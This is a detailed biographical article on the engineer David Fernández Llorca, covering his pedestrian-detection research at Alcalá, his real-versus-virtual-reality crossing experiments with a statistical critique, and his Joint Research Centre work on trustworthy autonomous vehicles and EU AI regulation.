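# David Fernández Llorca: career and work on intelligent vehicles and trustworthy AI

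## Education, university career and move to the European Commission

David Fernández Llorca is a Spanish telecommunications engineer who works on computer vision for vehicles and on the assessment of artificial intelligence. He is a full professor in the Computer Engineering Department of the University of Alcalá, near Madrid, and a scientific officer at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service. For roughly the first fifteen years of his career, he built systems that let cars detect pedestrians and other vehicles and, later, predict what they would do next. At the JRC he began studying how to assess whether autonomous vehicles, which drive without needing human supervision, are trustworthy. More recently he has written, including in a 2026 paper in *Science*, about testing general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products.

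### Alcalá and three stays abroad

Fernández Llorca received his degree in telecommunications engineering from Alcalá in 2003 and his doctorate there in 2008, according to *David Fernández-Llorca*, his biography on the website of the university's research group on intelligent vehicles and traffic technologies (INVETT). His supervisor was Miguel Ángel Sotelo, who had finished his own thesis at Alcalá, on camera-guided unmanned road vehicles, in 2001. The two were publishing together before Fernández Llorca finished his doctorate, and in 2004 they presented a camera-based cruise control at a robotics conference in Sendai, Japan.

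For his doctoral thesis, *Stereo Vision Based Pedestrian Detection System for Assisted Driving*, Fernández Llorca (2008) put two cameras on a car, used the difference between their images to estimate each object's distance, and trained a classifier on thousands of samples from real traffic to distinguish pedestrians from everything else. Part of his motivation was European policy, which he would only later study in its own right. The Commission was pressing carmakers to halve deaths by 2010 from the 2001 level, and up to 2005 manufacturers had met its demands by changing the shape of vehicle fronts. He argued that the next step seemed to call for active measures such as automatic braking, which need a sensor that can estimate the time left before an impact. The University of Alcalá gave him its award for the best doctorate of 2008.

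He spent part of 2005 and 2006 at Trinity College Dublin with the computer scientist Gerard Lacey, with whom he patented a camera system that monitors hand washing. In 2008 he went to the research department of the carmaker Daimler in Ulm, Germany, to work under Dariu Gavrila, a specialist in detecting pedestrians from moving vehicles. In his thesis, he had computed depth only at the edges of objects, which requires less computation. With Gavrila and Christoph Keller, he worked on dense stereo, which estimates depth across the whole image. This work led to two papers, in 2009 and 2011, with Keller as first author. In 2009, Fernández Llorca also co-founded Vision Safety Technologies, a spin-off company intended to sell computer vision systems for inspecting roads.

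In 2019, he visited John Tsotsos's laboratory for active and attentive vision at York University in Toronto, where he worked on cars in neighbouring lanes rather than pedestrians. In *Two-Stream Networks for Lane-Change Prediction of Surrounding Vehicles* (2020), Fernández Llorca, Biparva and colleagues sought to predict whether a nearby vehicle is about to change lane, using a type of neural network that other researchers had designed to recognise human actions in video. The same four authors continued the work in *Video action recognition for lane-change classification and prediction of surrounding vehicles* (2021).

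### Professor, administrator and head of a group

Between these stays he held administrative posts at the university. By his own account, he was vice-director of the Computer Engineering Department from 2012 to 2017 and head of its teaching area for systems engineering and automation from 2012 to 2018. From 2017 to 2019 he was vice-director of the Polytechnic School, where he also managed internships and relations with companies and foreign universities. His biographies do not give the date he became a full professor, but he was one by 2022, according to the short biography of him in *Testing predictive automated driving systems* (Izquierdo, Salinas and colleagues, 2022).

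The projects he led were mostly small and practical. *David Fernández Llorca*, the University of Alcalá's staff profile of him, lists the budget and principal investigator of each. In 2007, a year before his doctorate, he led a consultancy on cameras for traffic control with a budget of just under €19,000. Spain's traffic authority later funded two of his projects at a little under €50,000 each, one on a pedestrian crossing that adapts to people with disabilities (2014–2015) and one on whether cameras can replace other speed-measuring devices (2015–2016). The profile also lists consortium projects with budgets above €15 million, but other people led those and he was one of many researchers. The largest project he led alone had a budget of about €97,000 and was Alcalá's part in a Madrid programme on vehicle safety that ran from 2019 to 2023.

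In 2016 INVETT won the prize for the best fully automated team at a driving competition. In 2018 the Intelligent Transportation Systems Society of the IEEE, the international engineers' association, gave Fernández Llorca its award for researchers under 40.

Sources disagree on whether Fernández Llorca still leads INVETT. On the group's website, he calls himself its "former lead". The university still names him as coordinator, and INVETT's *Intelligent Vehicles and Traffic Technologies*, an undated information sheet, lists him and his colleague Ignacio Parra as coordinators. His own description is probably the better guide. It mentions a 2023 appointment, so he wrote or revised it well after he moved to the Commission, and he would have little reason to call himself the former lead of a group he still ran. The university's entry may only record who is formally responsible. He certainly led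 the group, but it is unclear whether he still has a formal title in it.

### The move to Seville

No biography of Fernández Llorca gives the date he joined the JRC. The offices he held at the Polytechnic School ended in 2019, the year of his stay in Toronto, and in 2021 the JRC published *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, a report by Fernandez Llorca and Gomez (2021), so the move falls between those years. He remained a professor after the move, and Alcalá's list of projects shows him in charge of the Madrid programme until April 2023. When Izquierdo, Salinas and colleagues wrote up their tests of automated driving in 2022, he signed as a JRC officer and acknowledged JRC funding for his part in the experiment, which was otherwise Alcalá's.

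The JRC supplies the Commission with scientific evidence for policy but does not make the rules. A scientific officer there is a staff researcher who writes studies and develops methods that the departments in charge of a law can use. Fernández Llorca works in a team called HUMAINT, short for "human behaviour and machine intelligence". According to Universitat Pompeu Fabra's announcement, *Emilia Gómez will lead the JRC project HUMAINT*, it began as a three-year project at the JRC's site in Seville to study how machine learning might affect human behaviour and the welfare of society. The project became a permanent team. According to the Commission's Knowledge4Policy page, *Human behaviour and machine intelligence (HUMAINT)*, the researchers now also define methods for trustworthy AI and contribute to EU policy on AI. They study recommender systems, face processing, chatbots and automated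 driving, where a vehicle engineer's expertise is clearly relevant.

Much of the team's present work concerns two European laws. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose. It has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which is strictest about systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks that come from the most capable models. The Digital Services Act governs online platforms. To help supervise the largest platforms, the Commission set up the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), which examines how their algorithms work. HUMAINT contributes to both laws as part of ECAT, according to the profile of Gómez by CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection. Fernández Llorca names both HUMAINT and ECAT in describing his post.

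The phrase "trustworthy AI", which recurs in the titles of his publications from 2021 on, refers here to seven non-binding requirements drawn up by a group of experts convened by the Commission: human oversight, robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, societal well-being and accountability. The Joint Research Centre pointed out in a brief on autonomous vehicles that the requirements in the AI Act are based on a subset of these seven, so assessing a system against them can be useful preparation for the law.

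### Posts and editorial roles

Besides the professorship and the JRC post, Fernández Llorca has been editor-in-chief of *IET Intelligent Transport Systems*, a journal of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, since 2020. He was an associate editor of the corresponding IEEE journal for the eight years before that. Since 2023 he has also been a section editor-in-chief at *Applied Sciences*. This is almost certainly the transportation and future mobility section, because *Editorial Board for section 'Transportation and Future Mobility'* lists a chief editor who belongs to Alcalá's Computer Engineering Department and has the same research interests.

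An editor-in-chief oversees the publication of other people's research, so the papers in these journals are evidence of Fernández Llorca's own views only when he is an author. One such paper is *Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation* (2021), a survey of methods for measuring a vehicle's speed with cameras, which appeared in the IET journal during his editorship.

He also belongs to the expert group on the AI Index of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. This is the role least certain to be current, because the OECD's undated page, *David Fernández Llorca*, is probably some years old. Its count of his publications is over 150, compared with over 130 in the 2022 paper and over 200 in his own biography. That biography is the best evidence for his other roles. It dates from 2023 or later, so he likely, though not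 certainly, still held them at the end of 2026.

### Collaborators

Sotelo is by far his most frequent co-author. The University of Alcalá counted 101 joint publications up to 2024, twenty years after the cruise-control paper. These range from pedestrian detection to studies of how people behave in front of a driverless car. Sotelo was president of the IEEE's Intelligent Transportation Systems Society in 2018 and 2019.

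Ignacio Parra was a doctoral student in the same group and in 2010 finished his thesis on working out a vehicle's position from camera images. He and Fernández Llorca combined ways of describing a pedestrian's shape to a classifier, and from 2018 to 2021 they jointly led a €169,400 project on how autonomous vehicles and pedestrians anticipate each other. Iván García Daza has worked with Fernández Llorca mainly on measuring speed with cameras. The two led a project on this for the regional government of Castilla-La Mancha and wrote the 2021 survey with Antonio Hernández Martínez. They also worked on the gap between simulated and real driving.

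Rubén Izquierdo belongs to a younger generation. His doctorate, listed under 2020 in INVETT's *PhD Theses*, was on predicting the intentions of other vehicles, and he took part in the lane-change work with Tsotsos. He then became the main link between Alcalá's test vehicles and Fernández Llorca's research at the JRC. By 2024 the University of Alcalá had recorded eleven papers by Izquierdo with JRC researchers, including some on experiments at pedestrian crossings and in virtual reality. It recorded 27 for INVETT as a whole. Because Fernández Llorca counts as a JRC researcher, these figures reflect his continued work with his old group more than any wider partnership between the two institutions.

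At the JRC his closest collaborator is Emilia Gómez, who leads HUMAINT. She also trained as a telecommunications engineer but specialised in music technology, which she still teaches as a guest professor in Barcelona. He and Gómez wrote the 2021 report and a shorter journal article on the same subject. Ronan Hamon and Ignacio Sánchez joined them for a report on security and safety, *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles* (Kriston, Hamon and colleagues, 2023). Hamon also co-wrote a paper on what the AI Act implies for explainable AI, which aims to make a system's decisions understandable to people. Consorcio Madroño's *Fernández Llorca, David* lists a chapter on EU regulation that Sánchez wrote with Gómez, Fernández Llorca and Isabelle Hupont. Maria Eriksson worked with Fernández Llorca on a review of AI benchmarks, the fixed sets of test tasks that developers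 use to compare models.

The university's staff profile lists Fernández Llorca as the only author of several recent papers, including the article on trustworthy AI in the autonomous driving domain. The reference list of *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) shows that he wrote that article with Gómez, so the profile is not a reliable guide on its own to who did what.

### Whose views the JRC papers express

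Joint Research Centre (JRC) reports carry a standard disclaimer. In *JRC Essentials*, it states that the contents "do not necessarily reflect the position or opinion of the European Commission" and that the Commission is not responsible for any use readers make of them. The report by Kriston and colleagues opens with the same disclaimer.

The views in these papers are therefore not Commission policy, even when they concern a law that the Commission proposed. Any interpretation of the AI Act by Fernández Llorca and his co-authors is an expert reading with no legal force.

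Such sentences may not all express his personal opinions, because nearly all the JRC papers are joint work, and he is the third of six authors on the 2023 report. The disclaimer means that readers should not attribute the authors' views to the institution, but it does not show how freely Commission employees can write about Commission legislation. A lack of criticism in a JRC report is therefore weak evidence that the authors had none. His own views are easiest to identify where the same position appears in papers with different co-authors, or where it follows from experiments he helped run at Alcalá before he had any connection with the Commission's AI policy.

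## Experiments with vehicles, cameras and pedestrians at Alcalá

Much of Fernández Llorca's engineering work at Alcalá used cameras to measure physical quantities. His doctoral system measured the distance to a pedestrian. When two cameras are mounted side by side, the same person appears at a slightly different horizontal position in each image. This shift, called the disparity, shrinks as the person moves away. If the cameras are a distance *B* apart and have a focal length of *f* pixels, a disparity of *d* pixels means the person is at a distance *Z* = *fB*/*d*.

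The formula also shows that such a system is less accurate at longer range, because the error in the estimated distance grows with the square of the distance. Suppose, for illustration, that the cameras are 30 cm apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A pedestrian 10 m away then produces a disparity of 30 pixels, and a one-pixel mistake changes the estimate by about 30 cm. At 30 m the disparity is only 10 pixels, and the same mistake changes the estimate by about 3 m. A car at 50 km/h covers 3 m in about a fifth of a second, which matters for automatic braking.

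To measure a car's speed with a camera, software finds the car in two frames, converts its movement in the image into metres of road, and divides by the time between the frames. The conversion depends on the camera's position and direction. If it overstates the distance by 5%, the measured speed will be 5% too high. At 120 km/h, that is an error of 6 km/h, which could decide whether a driver gets a fine.

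Fernández Llorca, García Daza and Hernández Martínez looked instead for a way to estimate speed by learning from example images. The publication list at Consorcio Madroño includes two of their papers on detecting speed in images from a driving simulator. In the second, from 2022, they aim for a method that does not depend on the camera's viewpoint. A simulator automatically provides the exact speed of every vehicle, but a system that works on synthetic images may fail on a real road.

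He names only one of his more than 12 patents in his INVETT biography, the hand-washing monitor SureWash, which he developed with Lacey in Dublin. SureWash had to recognise what a person's hands were doing, so it has more in common with his later work on predicting behaviour than with measuring distances.

INVETT won a prize for full automation at the 2016 Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge, where cars from different teams had to coordinate their manoeuvres by radio. The prize was not for winning the event overall, and because it went to the team, one can infer little from it about what Fernández Llorca himself contributed.

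### Crossing in front of a self-driving car

INVETT also has an automated test car, a production model that the group modified so that a computer can drive it. The group used it to move from detecting pedestrians to studying how they react. Most researchers who study how people behave in front of driverless cars use virtual reality (VR), because nobody can get hurt and every participant meets the same car. Their results are useful only if people behave in a headset as they would in the street. In *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*, Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) called any difference between the two a "behavioural gap" and tried to measure it. They had 18 people, aged 24 to 62, cross in front of a self-driving car at a real crossing on the Alcalá campus and at a virtual copy of it. Sergio Martín Serrano, of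 Alcalá, was the first of five authors. Fernández Llorca was the last and one of the two corresponding authors, and he acknowledged funding from HUMAINT.

The participant waited facing away from the road and turned round on a signal when the car was about 40 m away. Parked vehicles and plants blocked the view until the participant had taken two or three steps. The car approached at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) and braked at a constant rate of either 0.9 or 1.8 m/s². Braking distance is speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which gives about 39 m for the gentler braking and 19 m for the harder.

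With the gentler braking, the car began to slow at about the moment the participant turned round and took just over nine seconds to stop. With the harder braking, it continued at full speed for roughly another 20 m, so for about two and a half seconds its motion gave no sign that it would stop.

The team called the harder braking, at 1.8 m/s², "aggressive", although it is fairly mild. Martín Serrano, Méndez Blanco and colleagues (2024) described the same rate as moderate in a later experiment, reported in *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions*, and used 5 m/s² for an emergency stop. The campus experiment therefore mainly compares early and late braking.

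In half of the tasks, the car also used an external interface, a strip of lights on its front bumper. Red meant that nothing prevented the car from driving on, and green meant that it had detected the pedestrian and would stop if necessary. The strip turned green once the car had covered 30% of its braking distance, when it was still travelling at about 25 km/h.

In a warm-up, the car drove past without stopping and the participant only watched. Each participant then did four tasks in random order, one for each combination of the two kinds of braking with the light on or off. The car always stopped in these tasks. The real car carried a backup driver, ready to take over, and a supervisor in the back with an emergency stop.

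### What changed in virtual reality

The team mainly measured how far the car was from the crossing when the participant decided to cross. It identified that moment from video of the real crossings and from recorded movements in the virtual ones. It also timed how long participants took to decide after seeing the car, and asked them after each task how safe they had felt and how aggressive the braking had seemed.

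With the light off, people left a larger gap to the car in reality than in VR under both kinds of braking. They also reported feeling safer in reality, though this difference reached the usual 95% threshold only for the gentler braking. With the light on, neither difference was significant. The table gives the results of Martín Serrano and colleagues for each sign of greater caution in VR. Each percentage is one minus the p-value. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the two settings did not differ.

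| Sign of greater caution in VR | Gentler braking, light off | Harder braking, light off | Gentler braking, light on | Harder braking, light on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller gap to the car | 99.8% | 99.3% | 88.0% | 77.6% |
| Felt less safe | 99.4% | 92.2% | 55.6% | 28.1% |
| Took longer to decide | 95.9% | 88.4% | 67.5% | 33.9% |
| Braking seemed more aggressive | 67.7% | 87.9% | 58.3% | 30.1% |
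| All four combined | 99.9% | 99.7% | 72.5% | 26.4% |

Whether the light was on or off, people looked at the car for longer in VR in all four tasks, especially while they were already crossing. They also walked slightly more slowly. The team attributed this to curiosity about the virtual car and left looking time out of the combined score.

In the real-world tests, the light led people to cross earlier only when the car braked gently, but in VR it did so with harder braking too. The team concluded that participants gave priority to the car's motion in reality and were influenced more by the light in VR.

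That conclusion is a little too simple. In reality, people left a larger gap when the car braked gently without the light than when it braked harder with it, but they felt equally safe in both cases. In VR, the gaps did not differ significantly, but people felt safer when the car braked harder with the light. Both measures favoured the light more in VR than in reality, though neither reversed. A designer who had tested the light only in VR would still have overrated it for a car that brakes late, which is when a pedestrian most needs the information.

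*Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger set of tests at a real crossing on the campus, in which 32 people each took a turn as pedestrian and as passenger. Fernández Llorca was again the last author. The light made pedestrians more confident that the car would yield under both kinds of braking, but they stepped into the lane earlier only when the braking was gentle. A questionnaire alone would not have revealed this difference between reported confidence and behaviour when the car braked late. A screen showed passengers when the car had detected a pedestrian, which raised their confidence only under the harder braking. Izquierdo and colleagues suggest that a smooth stop already gives passengers the information they need.

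This agrees with the real-world half of the VR comparison but does not independently confirm it. Both papers build on field tests the group first reported in 2023, so their samples may share some participants. The papers also describe the light differently. According to Izquierdo and colleagues, it turned green as soon as the car began to brake.

After the experiment, 24 of the 32 participants said they were more confident about meeting an autonomous vehicle as a pedestrian, and one was less confident. The increase is unsurprising, since the car had just stopped for them all four times. It may not carry over to traffic in which cars sometimes fail to yield.

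### How far the comparison can be trusted

The 99.9% in the table is one minus a combined p-value, not the probability that a behavioural gap exists. The combined p-value comes from Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of several p-values and multiplies the sum by −2. If the tests are independent and there is no real difference, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom for each test. For harder braking with the light off, the four p-values are 0.007, 0.078, 0.116 and 0.121. They give a statistic of about 23.6 and a combined p-value of about 0.003, which appears in the table as 99.7%.

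A p-value is calculated on the assumption that there is no difference. Calculating the probability that a difference exists would also require knowing how plausible it was beforehand. The p-value does not measure the size of the difference in metres. The 26.4% is not evidence that people were more careful in reality, either. The team obtained 52.7% for that opposite hypothesis, which is just as inconclusive.

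The bigger problem is that the four measures are not independent. They all come from the same 18 people, and two of them measure nearly the same thing, because someone who watches an approaching car for longer before deciding will almost inevitably leave a smaller gap. When measures overlap like this, Fisher's method counts part of the evidence twice and exaggerates the result.

The Bonferroni correction is a cruder check that does not require the tests to be independent. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. For the two tasks with the light off, this gives about 0.008 and 0.028, so both still pass the 5% threshold. Correcting for all 16 comparisons in the table raises these values to about 0.03 and 0.11, and only the task with gentler braking passes. The evidence that these participants were more cautious in VR when the light was off is reasonable, but considerably weaker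 than one would expect from the figures of 99.9% and 99.7%.

The claim that the difference disappears when the light comes on is weaker still. With 18 people, a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it could easily miss a smaller one. With the light on, the estimated gap was still smaller in VR in both tasks. To show that the light brings behaviour in the two settings closer together, the team needed to test whether the difference shrank, but it tested each task separately.

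The cause of the difference is uncertain. Half of the participants had never worn a VR headset and another third had done so only once, so inexperience may explain some of the caution. Martín Serrano and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend practice crossings in future experiments. They also note that the picture refreshed only 15 to 20 times a second and that the virtual light was more conspicuous than the real one. People facing the real car may also have been bolder because the backup driver could brake.

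The order of the sessions also matters, but the team does not state it. If participants crossed the real road first, they already knew that the car would stop, which should have made them bolder in VR and made the measured gap smaller. If they used the headset first, practice could explain some of their boldness on the real road.

The authors tested one crossing on a sunny day, with a single car and no other pedestrians, and they write that the results do not readily generalise. They think others can reuse their method of pairing questionnaires with measured behaviour in matched real and virtual settings. They also published a result they had not hoped for. In *Digital twin in virtual reality for human-vehicle interactions*, which reported virtual tests at the same crossing, Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2023) stated that their goal was to verify that real and virtual responses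 did not differ significantly, and so to validate the use of VR.

### Other comparisons of real and virtual crossings

The team described its study as the first to assess whether people behave realistically in VR experiments on autonomous driving, which is true only in a narrow sense. *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments* (Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues, 2021) had already compared a test track with two kinds of simulator, using 30 people in each setting. Participants watched two cars go by and stepped forward if they thought the gap between the cars was long enough to cross. They accepted 47.5% of the gaps on the track and 36.0% in a headset.

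That is the same direction as at Alcalá, from a larger sample, which makes it more credible that people are more cautious in headsets. But in Schneider and colleagues' study, the cars had human drivers and did not yield, nobody actually crossed, and different people took part in each setting, with the track in Germany and the simulators in France. Schneider and colleagues also cite two earlier comparisons that contradict each other, one of which found that people accepted smaller gaps in VR. The Alcalá experiment was new in having people walk all the way across in front of a self-driving car both in reality and in VR.

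Later work suggests that the validity of a simulation depends on what it is used for. Kalantari, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Validity of Multiparticipant Distributed Simulation*, put a driver and a pedestrian in the same virtual scene and compared their behaviour with recordings from similar places in the same British city. They found good relative validity, meaning that the patterns of behaviour matched even if the exact values did not. By that standard the Alcalá results are mixed. Gentler braking led people to cross earlier both in VR and in the real-world test, and so did the light when the braking was gentle. With harder braking, the light had an effect only in VR.

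In *Differences in street crossing behavior between virtual and real environments*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 179 people walk and run across a real road and a matched virtual one. Speed, stride length and path differed, but limb angles did not. Zou and colleagues recommend a spacious room, normal speeds and walks of no more than about 2.8 m. Neither their experiment nor Kalantari's repeats the one at Alcalá, because neither tests how people respond to a self-driving car with a light. But the difference in speed fits the slower walking that Martín Serrano and colleagues saw.

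The behavioural gap also makes the group's own VR results harder to interpret. In their cross-cultural experiment, Martín Serrano and colleagues had 15 people in Alcalá and 15 in Sydney cross alongside virtual pedestrians who behaved cautiously or recklessly. Participants tended to cross with the group, even though reckless companions made them feel less safe. In most of the nine tasks, the Spanish participants entered the road with the car further away, which the team interpreted as greater daring. But participants in Spain wore a Meta Quest 2 headset and those in Australia an HTC Vive, so if the headset itself can change how cautious people are, it may account for some of the difference between the countries.

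## Assessments of autonomous vehicles and of liability for AI

The experiments at Alcalá measured how a few dozen people behaved in front of one car. At the JRC, Fernández Llorca addressed the broader questions of what an authority should check before it allows a driverless car on the road and who should have to prove what after a crash. This work relies on literature reviews, expert judgement and hypothetical cases, with almost no new measurements, so its strength depends on its reasoning.

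### The seven requirements applied to a car

In their December 2021 report, Fernandez Llorca and Gomez worked out what each of the seven requirements for trustworthy AI would mean for a car. The Commission's expert group had written the requirements for AI in general, and as far as Fernandez Llorca and Gomez knew, nobody had applied them to cars before. The expert group had already turned its requirements into a checklist, which the two summarised as 70 criteria, ranging from stop buttons and simulated hacking to job losses.

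An autonomous vehicle contains many AI systems, which they sorted into five layers. Localisation finds the car's position to within a few centimetres by matching sensor data to a detailed map. Scene understanding detects people and vehicles and predicts their movements. Path planning chooses a trajectory, control turns it into steering and braking, and user interaction covers communication with passengers and people outside the car.

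An assessor could examine each layer separately or the car as a whole. Fernández Llorca and Gomez chose the whole car because it was more feasible and they wanted to cover every criterion. They conceded that separate assessments would deal better with the peculiarities of each layer. In practice, an engineer cannot tell from a verdict on the whole car whether the detector or the planner needs fixing.

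They then placed each criterion in one of three bands: critical in the short term, important in the medium term, or with an impact in the long term. Because this scale combines relevance and urgency, it cannot represent a criterion that will be critical, but only in twenty years. In their summary, they also say they rate maturity, but the chart covers only relevance and time horizon, and they discuss maturity in the text. The two authors made the ratings themselves, based on their reading of the literature. Seven colleagues, all from the JRC or the Commission's justice department, reviewed the report. There is no second set of ratings to show how far other experts would have agreed.

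Judging by the text, many of the least mature areas in 2021 involved how people interact with the car. Researchers knew much less about how a car should communicate with pedestrians than with its driver. Designs for passengers with disabilities existed only as concepts, and nobody had yet studied bias in the interfaces. On the technical side, tests of what a car does after a failure were at an early stage, and tracing was also weak. Carmakers must be able to link each safety requirement to the code that fulfils it and the test that checks it, but a neural network has no particular lines of code for recognising a child.

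The pair also published "Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Requirements in the Autonomous Driving Domain" (Fernandez-Llorca and Gomez, 2023), an eleven-page article in the magazine *Computer*. Fernández Llorca and eleven co-authors (2025) later wrote that the scope of this early work was so broad that it did not cover some requirements in enough detail.

The EU research project AI4CCAM based its method partly on the report, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Methodology for trustworthy AI in CCAM* (2023). The same notice lists the report among "current European guidelines", which overstates its status, because a JRC study is not binding.

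### One crossing, several requirements

A driverless car approaching a pedestrian crossing films everyone near the road. Its passengers can consent before the trip, but there is no way to ask every passer-by. Blurring faces before storing the images would protect privacy, but it would also hide where pedestrians are looking, which helps software predict whether they are about to step out. Fernandez Llorca and Gomez therefore preferred to replace each face with a synthetic one that keeps the gaze, expression, age, sex and skin tone.

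They wrote that data protection law would no longer apply to images without personal data. That is correct, but replacing a person's face may not remove all personal data, because clothing, place and time can also identify someone. The car could avoid much of the problem by processing images immediately and keeping only anonymous positions, but developers want stored images to improve the system, and investigators may need them after a crash.

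The features that remain after this treatment raise a question of fairness. A child at the kerb is more likely than an adult to run into the road, so the car might slow down for the child and keep its speed for the adult. Fernández Llorca and Gómez did not regard this as discrimination, because the aim is to keep both equally safe. But they wanted a strict ban on using such features to decide whom to hit when a collision is unavoidable. For this reason they criticised the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected more than 40 million answers to dilemmas of that kind. They also thought it had given the public the false impression that engineers program cars to crash into certain types of people.

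Equal safety also requires the car to detect everyone equally well. Brandao (2019) found that pedestrian detectors missed children and women more often than adults and men, and Wilson and colleagues (2019) found lower precision for people with darker skin. In the report, Fernández Llorca and Gómez called these results preliminary.

Even an unbiased detector makes mistakes, and its developers must choose which kind to accept more of. The detector estimates the probability that each object is a pedestrian, and the car reacts if the probability is above a threshold. Suppose it assesses 10,000 objects, of which 100 are pedestrians. With a high threshold it might miss 20 pedestrians and mistake about 10 other objects for people, while with a low threshold it might miss only one pedestrian but raise 495 false alarms. Each false alarm could make the car brake suddenly and be hit from behind. Fernandez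 Llorca and Gomez argued that choosing between these errors is a policy decision as well as a technical one, and that policymakers should consider which error matters more.

A driverless car that always stops creates another difficulty, because pedestrians who know it will stop can cross whenever they like and hold it up. They usually hesitate to step in front of a human driver, who may be distracted or may not yield. The economist Adam Millard-Ball described this in 2018 as a game of "crosswalk chicken". Fernandez Llorca and Gomez suggested addressing it through education and the law. They gave no measurements of how often it happens, and the Alcalá experiments did not test it, although most participants there became more confident after the car had stopped for them.

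The transparency requirement may make this worse. The report recommends marking driverless cars clearly on the outside so that people know they are dealing with a machine, but the marking would also let pedestrians identify which cars are safe to step in front of.

### Words and safety targets

The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere, at any time). Fernández Llorca and Gómez proposed using three terms instead of these six levels.

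| SAE level | Proposed word | Role of the person in the car | Responsibility for driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Assisted | Driver with help from the system | Full |
| 3 | Automated | Backup driver who takes over on request | Shared |
| 4–5 | Autonomous | Passenger | None |

Their main reason was that the words make the person's role and responsibility clear, which terms such as "partial" and "conditional" automation do not. They also saw little point in separating Level 4 from Level 5, because they expected every system to have some limits.

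In the 2021 version of its standard, SAE International objects to the word "autonomous", arguing that even the most advanced systems follow algorithms and users' commands, so they do not govern themselves. It adds that a car relying on messages from other vehicles is not independent. Fernández Llorca and Gómez replied that the levels concern only how a car drives, while the choice of destination always remains the user's. They also saw no difference in autonomy between a car that receives the colour of a traffic light by radio and one that detects it with a camera.

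The second reply is convincing. Anyone who gives the first largely concedes the point, because it takes "autonomous" to mean "able to drive without supervision", which is less than self-government. Still, EU law uses the word in much the same way. Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 defines a fully automated vehicle as one built "to move autonomously without any driver supervision". Fernández Llorca has not always kept to the distinction himself. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, which he co-wrote, uses "AV" for both automated and autonomous vehicles.

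Surveys in the report suggest that the public wants driverless cars to be far safer than the average driver, with answers ranging from 75% safer to a hundred times safer. Fernández Llorca and Gomez attributed this partly to psychology, since most people think they drive better than average and tend to distrust algorithms. They asked whether society could accept cars that are only as good as the average driver, or slightly better. They cited an estimate by Kalra and Groves (2017) that cars only 10% safer could save hundreds of thousands of lives, a benefit that a stricter target would postpone.

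A small improvement in safety is very hard to verify. The 95% margin of error on a count of *N* deaths is about 2√*N*, so a 10% reduction is detectable only when 0.1*N* exceeds 2√*N*, which requires *N* to be above 400. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million km, a round figure for illustration, autonomous vehicles would have to drive 40 billion km to show a 10% reduction. An 80% reduction would be detectable within 1 billion km. Fernández Llorca and Gómez knew that road testing alone was impractical and called for new methods of assessing safety. Until those methods exist, a regulator who accepts a 10% improvement has to accept it largely on trust.

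### What vehicle tests miss

In March 2022, three JRC units held a two-day online workshop on testing AI in vehicles, with 14 talks. Kriston and colleagues reported that testers treated the vehicle as a black box, recording how it moved in a limited number of situations without examining the decisions behind its movements. The workshop led to *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, a review with Fernández Llorca as first author, published in final form in July 2025. Twenty-one academics took part in the first stage, and a smaller group then reviewed the research on cybersecurity, transparency, robustness and fairness. The review gives specialists' informed opinion on existing work and does not report tests of actual cars.

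The clearest weakness concerns robustness. Testers cannot put real people in danger, so they use standard dummies on moving platforms, and they publish the procedures in advance. A manufacturer could tune its car to brake for the dummy without making it better at recognising pedestrians in different clothes. Kriston and colleagues added that the situations hardest for a human driver may not be the hardest for a machine, so a test that seems demanding may be misleading.

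Newer rules deal with part of this. According to the review, the EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems sets requirements for a range of conditions instead of a few fixed tests, and authorities can retest cars already on the market. In 2021, Fernández Llorca and Gómez suggested starting some track tests from random conditions and using virtual reality to bring real human behaviour into simulations. In the later comparison at Alcalá, people crossed more cautiously in a headset than without one when the car had no light to signal its intentions, which counts against relying on virtual reality, at least without a correction.

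A test result also shows little about why a car passed. The car may brake because it recognised a pedestrian or because it reacted to something peculiar to the track. Kriston and colleagues thought methods for explaining AI decisions could help distinguish the two. Researchers still lacked an agreed vocabulary for acceptable explanations, including statements of what the car would have done in a different scene.

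Attackers can threaten a car's cybersecurity without breaking into its computers. The 2021 report describes experiments in which researchers misled recognition systems with stickers on traffic signs and 3D-printed an object that laser sensors failed to detect. Fernández Llorca and Gómez wanted approval tests to include such attacks. Three months later, workshop participants were still calling for a matrix showing how ready certification was for each type of attack and for natural disturbances.

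Kriston and colleagues found too little data to assess whether automated vehicles are fair or how bias affects safety. The detector studies by Brandao and by Wilson and colleagues do not provide that data, because they counted errors in images, and a missed detection in one image does not necessarily lead to a collision.

### Type approval and the AI Act

Before a manufacturer can sell a new vehicle model in the EU, an authority must check that it meets the technical rules, a procedure called type approval. In *Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a Joint Research Centre policy brief, Fernández Llorca and Gómez argued that this check should include elements of the AI Act. They reasoned that AI performs most of the tasks in a driverless car and that its failure can kill people who never agreed to the risk. The Commission was also still drafting its rules on automated driving,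 which they saw as an opportunity to go beyond safety and robustness.

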